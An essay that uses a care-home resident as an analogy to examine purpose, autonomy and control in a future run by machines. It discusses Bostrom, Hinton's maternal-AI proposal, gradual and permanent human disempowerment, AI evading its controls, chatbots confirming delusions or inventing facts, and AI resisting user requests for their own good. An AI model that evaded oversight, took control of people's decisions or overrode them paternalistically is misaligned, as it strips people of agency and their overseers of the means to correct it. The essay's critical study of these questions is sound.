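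Frail residents could do better or worse than these participants. A chatbot would displace less human company for someone whose friends have all died, but she may also find it harder to look for more. Companions can sometimes bring people together, as in a study Sharkey and Sharkey describe, where care home residents talked to one another more when they had PARO with them, and one previously quiet woman became cheerful and talkative. A companion may therefore do more good in the lounge than alone with a resident in her bedroom.

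### From weeks to decades

Residents in the Australian trial spent an average of about six and a half hours with the seal in total. Irene could spend that long with a machine every day for sixty years. Her pleasure might fade, as theirs did, or she might become so attached to a companion with decades of shared memories that she could hardly manage without it.

A long attachment would also make her dependent on the manufacturer. Sparrow expects robots to become obsolete quickly as companies stop supporting old models. In late 2024 Embodied, the American maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working because they depended on its servers. Children had to say goodbye to something they thought of as a friend. After Schulz's students stopped visiting, the residents who had gained most declined sharply, so losing a companion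 after thirty years could do serious harm.

Irene's abilities might also fade if a machine did too much for her. An aide has other people to help, so a resident sometimes has to button her own blouse. A machine that was always available could do it for her every day for decades. The man in the smart flat was partly protected from this because the system stepped in only when he left something on. A home could program its machines to wait, or to let Irene try first, but she would need a way to tell them when she wanted help.

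Moyle and colleagues tested a robotic seal in homes where staff still washed and fed the residents. Their results don't show what happens to people who have only machines to look after them, and a longer trial of the same kind wouldn't either. Filming residents with their robots wouldn't show how other people's habits change. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that a daughter who can check on her mother through a remote-controlled robot will be less likely to visit. She might visit every Sunday in the first year and only at Christmas by the tenth. Researchers would have to count visits for years, both in homes with the robot and in homes without it, because daughters may also visit less as they move away or grow old.

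## Purpose and activity when machines do the necessary work

Even if robots washed and fed every resident of Irene's home, people outside would still grow the food and repair the robots. Irene could also be useful, perhaps by sitting with a frightened neighbour or teaching an aide's son to read music. If machines instead did all the work for everyone, and did it better than people could, nobody would have to wait for an aide. But the neighbour could also get better company from a machine, and the boy could get better lessons from one.

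In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) calls this condition "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort any more. He supposes that people have avoided the dangers of AI. Not everyone expects such a world soon. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

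### A world that needs nobody's help

Bostrom thinks the loss of paid work is the smaller problem. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls this loss "shallow redundancy" and would respond with a culture that teaches people to use their leisure well. People without jobs could still get fit, learn Greek and bring up their children.

In "deep redundancy", people would have no practical reason to exercise or study either. Tiny robots could condition a woman's muscles while she slept, and a machine could edit her brain so that she woke up knowing Greek. She could still study the language, but she wouldn't need to do so to read Homer.

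Bostrom doubts even the exception that looks safest, bringing up children. Arena Magazine's *A solved world* describes his example of an AI nanny, attentive and "flawed in all the right ways", that might do the job better than the parents. A father who insisted on doing it himself might be putting his own need for purpose ahead of his daughter's upbringing. Chace adds that parenting couldn't fill a very long life. Twenty-five years is nearly a third of an 80-year life but only 2.5% of a thousand-year one.

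In *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He wonders whether people without these obligations would become "contented pleasure blobs". Irene has already lost many of hers, since nobody expects her to cook or pay a bill.

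But Irene's life differs from life in what Bostrom calls a solved world. She has little control over her days, though other people could still need her. If people kept control of the machines, someone in a solved world might control every hour of her day and be needed by nobody. If that person's life went badly, lack of autonomy would not be the reason. So a case for giving Irene her chequebook back doesn't show that people would live well once machines did everything, even if they all had autonomy.

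### What Bostrom thinks would be left

Bostrom is fairly optimistic about such a life. He proposes what The Independent quotes as "five rings of defence" against futility:

- pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily
- rich experience, such as enjoying beauty or understanding a deep truth
- activities that are worth doing for their own sake
- "artificial purpose", meaning a goal that someone adopts in order to have something to pursue
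- "sociocultural entanglement", meaning ties to other people that make it matter who does a thing, as with a present made by hand

The first two are open to the same objections as the experience machine. Bostrom does answer the worry about boredom. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. She could still enjoy tea even though deep truths might run out. Fischer made much the same point about food and music.

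Meaning is harder to supply. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world would not meet the standard of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who thinks a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now. Wolf would agree only if the appreciation were active.

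Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but Hammerton complains that he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Objective list theorists have the same trouble weighing Irene's music against her lost autonomy.

### The big retirement and the risk of getting there

In 2026 Steven Levy interviewed Bostrom for Wired about humanity's "big retirement". Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes Bostrom calling himself a "fretful optimist" and saying that AI would probably raise the life expectancy of people now alive, even if it is quite risky. Bostrom (2026) makes the full argument in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building AI far more capable than humans is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease than like Russian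 roulette.

The simplest version of his calculation has three steps:

1. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average.
2. If superintelligence abolished ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Average remaining life would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
3. If there is a probability *x* that superintelligence kills everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

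This doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation covers only the average lifespan of people who already exist, so it leaves out the loss of all future generations. It also ranks a small chance of living 1,400 years above a certain 40, a gamble most people would probably refuse. When Bostrom allows for the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, the best choice in his model is often to delay, usually by less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as mostly favouring haste, a position he finds abhorrent. International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that there is no clinical evidence that anyone could live for 1,400 years.

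Bostrom also multiplies the years by their quality, and expects life after superintelligence to be much better than life now. Someone who expects it to be worse can use the same formula. If a year without purpose were worth a tenth of a present year, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 71%. It would reach zero only if such a year were worth a thirty-fifth of a present year, because 1,400 of them would then equal 40 present years.

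Purpose matters far more if the gain in years is modest. In another of Bostrom's cases, people would live 60 more years instead of 40, and the break-even risk is 33%. If those 60 years were only two-thirds as good as years are now, no risk would be worth taking. Anyone who would refuse Parfit's Drab Eternity will also object to multiplying years by quality.

### Games as the ideal activity

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people with no needs would play games, and that this would be an ideal life. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, for example, the player's goal is to get a ball into a hole, which anyone could describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the easiest method, carrying the ball there, and make her use a harder one, hitting it with a club. She accepts the rules because without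 them there would be no game.

The hero of Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* is the idle grasshopper of Aesop's fable. He imagines a utopia where machines supply every good on request, nobody has psychological troubles, and science has answered all its questions. A man there who enjoys carpentry decides to build a house. Since he could have had one by asking, building it with a hammer and saw is an unnecessary obstacle, and Suits defines playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. By that definition, a scientist who works out an answer she could have looked up is also playing a game. Suits concludes that people who didn't have to do anything would play games, and that playing games therefore makes up the ideal life.

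The argument has at least two weak points. First, people with no needs would surely still talk with old friends, and doing so involves no obstacles created by rules. Second, an activity isn't necessarily the best part of life because it would survive when everything else had become unnecessary. Nursing a sick friend may be better than golf, even though nobody would do it in a world without sickness.

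In "Games and the Good" (2006), Thomas Hurka argues that games can be good as well as enjoyable, because achieving something difficult is valuable in itself and good games are difficult by design. Difficult achievements are valuable partly because they take skill and a complicated plan. The value is in the process, so playing golf well can be worthwhile even though nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. But Hurka doesn't think games are the best kind of achievement. Someone who finds a cure for a disease has done something difficult and has also saved lives. On his view, people could still achieve a great deal if machines did all the necessary work, but they would lose the achievements that matter most.

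John Danaher, a philosopher and legal scholar, accepts that loss. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that most paid work is bad for the people who do it, so they should welcome its end. But he worries that machines will break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. His preferred solution is a "virtual utopia", in which machines deal with practical matters and people develop their skills, friendships and virtues through games and other activities where little is at stake. A village chess club would count, because "virtual" needn't mean computer-generated. Danaher also wants people to be free to choose among many such ways of living, unlike in Irene's home, where staff pick the entertainment.

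Chess gives some support to this hope, because people evidently still enjoy the game even though machines play it better. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, one of the greatest players ever. According to Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence*, more people now play chess than ever before, and the website Chess.com has more than 150 million members.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that the example of chess applies to most work. In *İnsanlık yapay zekâ sonrası yeni anlam kaynakları bulabilecek mi?*, an article in a Turkish newspaper, he points out that chess, unlike back-office accounting, was always a game, though some people made a living from it. A bookkeeper who took pride in catching errors may see no point in catching them for fun. Most chess players also have jobs, families or studies, so the popularity of chess doesn't show that games could fill a whole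 life.

### Are purposes real if somebody sets them up?

Suits himself raised the most troubling objection. Near the end of the book, the grasshopper has a vision in which people in his utopia learn that their carpentry and science are only games, and decide that their lives are not worth living.

Activities might still have a real purpose when machines do the necessary work. A climber could take a helicopter to the top of a mountain, but few people would call her climb pointless, because she wants to climb the mountain and not just be at the top. Bostrom makes the same point about golf.

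It seems worse when somebody creates a need just so that another person can meet it. Astral Codex Ten describes a scheme from *Deep Utopia* in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then makes a real difference, and so does the pledger, by giving her a reason to climb. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and prefers the example of a team whose whole community wants it to win the World Cup.

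Suppose an aide hid a resident's glasses every morning so that Irene could find them. Irene would be giving real help, but she would feel foolish if she found out. In the Connecticut experiment, by contrast, residents on the fourth floor presumably knew that a nurse could have watered their plants, and could still enjoy keeping them alive. One test of an arranged purpose is therefore whether the person would still value it if they knew how it came about. Mountains, golf and plants pass this test, but the hidden glasses don't. The pledge may pass, since both people know about it, though it is hard to imagine anyone keeping it up for a century.

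Some purposes don't need to be arranged, because they depend on who acts. If a woman promised her grandmother that she would light a candle every year, a machine can't keep the promise for her. Bostrom's nanny may be better than parents at bringing up a child, but it doesn't make them completely redundant. The child may still want her own father at the school play, even if a machine would be a more attentive audience.

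These purposes last only as long as other people care who does the thing. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, mentioned a friend who still preferred to talk to him about her problems, but would rather talk to an AI than to some of her other friends. Those friends lost a way of being useful to her without having any choice in the matter.

Games could also suffer from too much knowledge. The same reviewer imagines a computer that predicts from a person's genes and training the most she will ever be able to lift, and doubts that weightlifting would still be a sport. Games would then need another source of uncertainty, such as real danger. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where people could suspend utopia, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. But she might change her mind after falling and beg for help. If rescuers have to come, the danger isn't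 quite real, and if they are forbidden to come, she has signed the sort of contract Mill thought no one should enforce.

### People who already live without work

In an American poll, 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) compares this view with research on people who don't work or don't need to. The four researchers work at Google DeepMind, an AI company. They used their judgement to choose the studies, favouring those that followed people over time or used events such as factory closures and lottery wins.

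Losing a job does serious harm. When a factory closes, everyone in it loses their job, however healthy or hard-working they are, so closures are good evidence of the effects of job loss itself. In a Danish study of closures, the death rate of workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher than expected in the first year and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare system. Lost income explains only part of the harm of unemployment. Life satisfaction and mental health also suffer, and more so the longer a person is out of work.

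Unemployed people seem to feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs. Many people don't enjoy working, and the unemployed have more time for things they like. A hedonist might conclude that losing a job does little harm apart from the illness and early deaths, while a life satisfaction theorist would think it does a great deal of harm.

Retired people usually do much better. In large American surveys, over 90% of them say they are satisfied with their lives. When the psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement, about 70% hardly changed, about 25% felt worse and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved, often after leaving stressful jobs. Wang found no group that got permanently worse, but the samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

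Chan and colleagues think choice is a large part of the explanation. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to stop working, for example because of illness, redundancy or the need to look after someone. Their well-being declines much as it does in unemployment. In several countries, voluntary retirees report better physical and mental health, even after adjustment for health, income and type of job. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

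This evidence is weaker than that from factory closures because nobody assigned people to voluntary or forced retirement, and statistical adjustment may miss some of the ill health that pushed people out of work. Unhappy retirees may also be more likely to say they had no choice. Still, studies of several quite different groups find that unwanted changes hurt most.

Lottery winners come closest to people whose living is provided by machines, because they get money without working for it. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one American study, where those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Winners tended to use the money to work more flexibly, and many in Sweden took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours. People with rewarding jobs were more likely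 to stay. A later Swedish study, by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020), found that big winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller.

People may keep working because work provides more than pay. The psychologist Marie Jahoda listed its other benefits as time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Some of these are easy to find outside work. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week become more satisfied with life and feel a greater sense of purpose, though volunteering for more than two hours adds little. Mental exercise may be harder to replace. Comparisons between countries with different retirement ages suggest that early retirement causes memory and other abilities to decline, which is a bad sign for Irene, who has sixty years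 of retirement ahead of her.

### Why retirees are an imperfect guide

Bostrom has offered children and retired people as models for a life without work. The AI Philosopher's *Nick Bostrom’s AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me* quotes him telling a New York Times podcast that retired people with enough money and perfect health "often have great lives", with travel, grandchildren, hobbies and golf. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left* adds aristocrats, bohemians, monks and athletes.

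The AI Philosopher objects that retired people have already contributed, and children will contribute later. Some evidence suggests that this matters to people. In a German study, unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Across Europe, depression among unemployed people fell by 23% once they passed the early retirement age. Apparently they felt better because nobody expected them to have a job any more.

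However, the same evidence suggests that the problem would shrink if everyone stopped working. A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or many people of the same sex in the region, are also out of work. The worst period might therefore be the transition, when machines have replaced some workers but not others.

A retiree differs from a person in a solved world in other ways too:

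| | Retiree who chose to stop | Unemployed person | Lottery winner | Person in a solved world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to give up work | Yes | No | Free to choose | No |
| Has enough money | Usually | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Most people of the same age have also stopped | Usually | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Other people need things she could do | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row is probably the most important. Retired people do well partly because they find other ways to be useful, which requires somebody to need their help. A retired bookkeeper can do the accounts of a food bank because some families can't afford food, and she looks after her grandson on Thursdays because his mother has a shift. In a solved world she could still garden and sing in her choir, but nobody would need the food bank. Volunteers also benefit more when they feel appreciated, and it is hard to feel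 appreciated for work that a machine would otherwise have done better.

The retiree chose to give up one job and could probably find another way to help. A person in a solved world could also choose how to spend every day, but she couldn't make herself needed. In that respect she would be more like someone forced out of a job, although she would have the money and company of a contented retiree. No existing group combines that lack of choice with those advantages, so the research can't show which would matter more.

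The experience of the Gulf states shows one danger of depending on a provider. In 2001, most Gulf states employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs were secure, well paid and not very demanding, and across the Arab countries public employees reported being happier than private-sector employees. After the oil price crash of the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities. When citizens objected, the authorities often responded with more repression.

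## Who decides in a future managed by machines

Gulf citizens had little say when their governments cut subsidies. A machine that managed a whole society might never cut anything, and everyone could live as comfortably as Irene, but they might still have no say in how it treated them. Philosophers worried about kind rulers of this sort long before machines could govern.

### The father and the guardian

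In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant imagined a government that treats its subjects as a father treats young children who can't yet tell what is good for them. The subjects wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy and rely on his kindness to make it happen. Kant called this the greatest despotism imaginable, although the ruler need not be cruel or even mistaken. He thought that people have a right to seek happiness in their own way, provided they leave others the same freedom, and that a ruler who decides for them violates that right even if they end up happier.

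The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville was more worried about what such care does to people. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he feared that democracies might create a vast, mild power that keeps citizens safe, supplies their needs, arranges their pleasures and manages their main affairs. Unlike a parent preparing children for adulthood, it would try to keep citizens in childhood. It would seldom force anyone to do anything, but its small, complicated rules would wear down people's will to act for themselves.

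Tocqueville didn't think elections would solve this. Citizens would choose their guardians every few years and then go back to depending on them, and he doubted that people who had stopped running their own affairs could choose well. He suspected that freedom matters more in small things than in large ones, which is close to Agich's view of everyday decisions.

Kant's objection applies however well the ruler governs. Tocqueville's is partly a prediction, so it could be wrong. Countries with generous pensions and free health care haven't obviously turned their citizens into children. But these countries are a weak test of his fear, because people still run those services and most citizens work.

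### Proposals for machines that look after people

In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to overtake people and thought of them as humanity's children. Some grown children look after their elderly parents, so he thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement. Taxes on robot companies would pay for pensions, and governments would lower the retirement age until most people qualified. But Moravec expected the machines to support people only for a while before humanity faded away, so the plan could suit an 80-year-old very well and still be bad for her great-grandchildren.

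The best-known recent proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that companies would fail to keep AI submissive because it would become much smarter than people and find ways around their controls. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that Hinton wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI instead. Hinton said that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

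Hinton offers this proposal mainly as a way to survive. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying of AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me". He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and at a later talk in Toronto he described the proposal as the best he could do so far. He is proposing that the machines do more than keep us comfortable. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes one of his Toronto slides, which said they should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential".

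Still, a baby can summon its mother by crying, but she decides what the crying means, where the family lives and which doctor to see. Irene's call button gives her about as much power as the baby has. Babies also grow up, with a good mother's help, but people might never catch up with the machines. Their childhood could then be permanent, which is what Tocqueville feared.

In an interview reported by Zhao (2025), Hinton argued that a caring AI would keep its maternal instincts even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to switch theirs off because their child would suffer. This only helps if developers get the instinct right to begin with. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose criticism TechCentral.ie reports, points out that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine that simulates caring might stop when its incentives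 change.

Hinton admitted in 2025 that he didn't know how to build such a machine. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) reports that there was still no reliable method when he repeated the idea in October 2026. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) suggests raising the machine as a child first. It would learn to care about people, and that care would set a boundary it would not cross for any gain to its own goals. Even if that worked, somebody would have to decide what counts as care. A machine could stay within the boundary and still run everyone's life if it had learned that caring for people means keeping them safe.

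The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, disagrees with him. Egan reports that she wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency, and thinks nobody should be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI company, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Hinton gave up on control because he expects AI to be far more intelligent than people. Neither Li nor Shear explains how people could keep their agency alongside such an AI, and Hinton doesn't explain how they could keep it if the AI cared for them like a mother.

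Some people in online debates about AI expect an outcome somewhere between extinction and Hinton's hopes. Superintelligent machines would need almost none of their resources to keep humanity alive and comfortable, so they might do it even if they cared about people only slightly. People would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were easy and safe. Machines that needed nothing from people would also have no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals. People could then live as they liked with the resources the machines allowed them, but they could never demand more. Critics reply that humans have let many species die out that they had the means to save. The argument therefore depends on the machines having at least some real concern for people.

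In that future, Irene could have her chequebook and front-door key while humanity as a whole controlled very little. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call this permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Humanity would have lost its influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it, though it might still be alive and prosperous.

People can now join with others to change a law or remove a government, and some succeed. A permanently disempowered humanity couldn't change anything the machines had settled, however many people agreed. Each person's loss might seem small, since hardly anybody today has a noticeable influence on the course of civilisation, and a hedonist would see no loss unless the comfort stopped.

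### Losing skills and losing interest

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of enfeeblement, in which machines take over so much work that people lose the knowledge they need to maintain their own civilisation. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) quotes his phrase for what people would become: "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Knowledge survives only if each generation learns it, and fewer people will train for years to do something a machine already does better. After a few generations, nobody could take over from the machines, and people might not know enough to tell whether their civilisation was heading in the right direction.

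Russell's remedy is cultural. He wants people to value autonomy, agency and ability for their own sake, because no technical fix will make them study engineering they don't need.

Rousse thinks Russell has misidentified the main danger, and that people stand to lose their capacity to care about things more than their skill. Caring, in Rousse's sense, means being involved with people and projects that matter to us, and it takes practice. Suppose something is wrong between Irene and her sister. Irene has to notice it, find words for it, invite her sister at the risk of being refused, and then arrange the visit and keep her promises. An AI assistant could detect the coolness in her sister's messages, draft a warm reply, recommend the best day and book the taxi. Irene would then have done little except turn up, even if the sisters had a lovely afternoon.

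This is a better explanation than the loss of skill for why a life like Irene's might be worse even if the machines never broke down. But Rousse offers no measurements, and help can also leave people with more energy for what they care about. A woman with arthritis who dictates her letters to a machine may write to her sister more often. Rousse's test allows for this, since it distinguishes systems that help people work out what matters to them from systems that do it for them. The same assistant could do either, depending on whether Irene asked it to type her letter or to decide what she felt.

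### What people already hand over to a chatbot

Some evidence about this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

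| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Conversations in which it seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents facts | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, but that would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

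In some of the worst cases, users asked what to say to a partner or relative, sent the chatbot's words and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others asked for instructions at nearly every step of their day, including whether to shower or eat first. The researchers could count harm only when the user revealed it in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

Users seem to like being told what to do, at least at first. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when people had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, often with signs of regret. Moderate and severe potential became more common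 between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

In Baltes's care homes, staff rewarded residents for being dependent. Here users reward the chatbot for taking over, and a company that trained its chatbot only to please them could make it take over more. The researchers tested a model of the kind used to score answers during training, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest had little effect on how common such replies were, so this training did little to encourage or discourage such behavior.

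The low rates are less reassuring about a life like Irene's because of how the researchers define disempowerment. By their definition, even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation, and deferring to somebody isn't disempowering in itself. Nor is losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, if people can still see the world accurately and act on their values without it. If Irene understands her finances and likes how the staff spend her money, she isn't situationally disempowered, even though she couldn't get her chequebook back. The study shows how often a conversation may lead people away from their own values, but not how much control over their lives they have given up willingly.

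### Comfort that depends on being needed

People might lose control even if every machine did what its user asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI would gradually outcompete people in these roles, and people would lose their ability to keep these systems working in their interest.

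Control could pass to machines gradually, without a single moment of takeover. A company replaces its accountants because the machines make fewer mistakes, and a ministry lets an AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. Each step may be sensible, like each of the small trade-offs that can lead an old woman into care. But strikes stop working once nobody needs the strikers' labor, and a government that gets its money from machines, as the Gulf states get theirs from oil, has less reason to listen to taxpayers.

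On this view, comfort lasts only while the system has some reason to provide it. One reply is that societies already support many people they don't need, such as pensioners, few of whom could go on strike. But pensioners can vote, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves. Machines won't retire, so they don't have the workers' reason to treat retired people well.

Hinton's proposal is a better reply, because a mother looks after her baby without needing anything from it. But the machines' maternal instinct would have to survive pressure from the companies and governments that own them, some of which could save money by spending less on people. Sharma and colleagues also think the trouble could start before AI works alone, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working by themselves for important work, even if what the teams produced fitted human values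 less well.

### Keeping a say

The obvious protection is a right to leave, which for a whole society means having somewhere else to live under different rules. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* cites, in a note, Nozick's idea of a world of many communities, each with its own vision of the good life. People may leave a community but may not impose its vision on others. Some communities could let machines decide nearly everything, and others could keep human doctors and farmers.

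The freedom to leave a community would mean little if the same machines supplied every other one, because moving would be like changing rooms in Irene's home. A community that could manage without the machines would probably be poorer, and its members might die of diseases that machines could cure elsewhere. Its children would also need a way out, since they never chose to live there.

People who stay need the power to change the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki don't regard handing work to machines as disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, could replace the machines, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. If people never use this power, it may be hard to tell whether they still have it. A parliament that accepts every recommendation from its AI may agree with them all, or may no longer know how to disagree. A town could test whether it can still replace its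 machines by running its water supply without AI for a week each year.

Two AI companies have made small attempts to give the public a say in how AI behaves. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked with a non-profit organisation to have about 1,000 people, chosen to represent the population, draft principles for a language model. The model trained on these principles showed less bias and did as well on other tests. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and changed some of the rules for its models, but rejected other suggestions as too risky. Both companies could have ignored what people said, so the public's say was no more secure than the control Schulz's residents had over their student visitors.

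Some decisions, such as who governs, whom to punish, and what machines may do, could be reserved for people even if machines would decide better. But a human judge might then jail an innocent man whom a machine would have acquitted, and having been judged by a person would do little to console him. A machine could advise the judge or have the power to reopen convictions, so that people kept the decision without having to make it alone. If Tocqueville was right that people need freedom in small matters, they should also keep decisions too minor for any constitution to cover, such as when to have a bath.

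Forethought's essay proposes a way to choose among these arrangements without first agreeing on the ideal society. The goal is "viatopia", a state from which humanity has a good chance of reaching an excellent future. A teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that an education will keep her options open. A society could similarly aim for wealth, knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, good public debate and a wide range of possible futures. This approach counts against any comfortable arrangement that people couldn't reverse, even one that nearly everybody now wants, because earlier generations were often sure of ideals that look terrible today.

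One difficulty is that the same list includes making these structures hard to overturn. Rules that keep the future open are then hard to change too, and somebody has to enforce them. If machines enforced them, people would have to trust the machines not to mistake a genuine change of mind for a threat.

### When an AI may refuse

Similar questions arise between one person and her AI, such as whether it should ever resist her requests because it expects her to be better off. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at several leading AI companies, think AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They point out that people hire lawyers and doctors for their judgement, not just to carry out orders, and still make the final choice themselves. They would train AI to resist short-term wishes that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals.

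They distinguish consented guidance, where the user authorises the system to hold her to her own goals, from imposition, where somebody else sets the goals. Suppose Irene tells her assistant in June to stop her from sending angry letters in January. When she dictates one, it could remind her of her request and hold the letter until morning. If she still wants to send it, the assistant should probably do so, because otherwise her June self would be governing her as firmly as the staff do. If the assistant had decided for itself that angry letters were bad for her, it would have had no right to delay the letter at all.

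Many cases won't be so clear. Someone may never have stated a long-term goal, or may have several that conflict. An assistant that infers her goals from years of conversation could easily find one that justifies what it was going to do anyway. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when such interference becomes an unjustified limit on liberty, and who has the standing to define flourishing. They don't settle either question, but they want many institutions and communities to share oversight instead of leaving it to one company or government. They also usefully suggest judging the AI by whether it helps someone finish a task while she builds the skills to do it, or at least supervise it, herself. A home that judged its staff this way would not count it as a success when Irene stopped asking about her money.

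### How far the care home comparison goes

In some ways, a future managed by machines could be better than this comparison suggests. Irene's bath days are set to suit the staff rota, but machines that were never short of time could give residents baths on request. Many of the rules that make care homes unpleasant would be unnecessary, and the remaining rules would be those that somebody defended as good for the residents.

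Those rules would be harder to justify than they are in a real home, because most people are not frail. A resident who can't stand safely gets something in return for her lost freedom, but a healthy 40-year-old gets much less. A woman keeps the right to manage her money if she can understand the decisions involved, even if her bank manager would make better ones. So a superintelligence's greater ability would not by itself justify treating everyone like a confused resident, even if, as Hinton said, AI might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Some choices about a machine-run economy may really be beyond human understanding, but people could still set its aims, as a patient who knows no surgery can decide what she wants an operation to achieve.

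Outsiders also watch over care homes, however imperfectly. It took legislators who didn't live in American homes to restrict tying residents down. Hinton mentioned that mothers look after their babies because of social pressure as well as instinct. If everyone were a resident, the only inspectors left might be other machines. They could be better inspectors than people, especially if rival organisations had built them, but the residents would still need some way to check them.

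A woman who hates her care home may be able to move to another, and managers who know this have some reason to treat her well. Researchers can also compare homes, as they did in the trials of ways to reduce restraint. A single system that managed the whole world would have no comparison group, so if people grew listless over fifty years, nobody could tell whether the machines had caused it.

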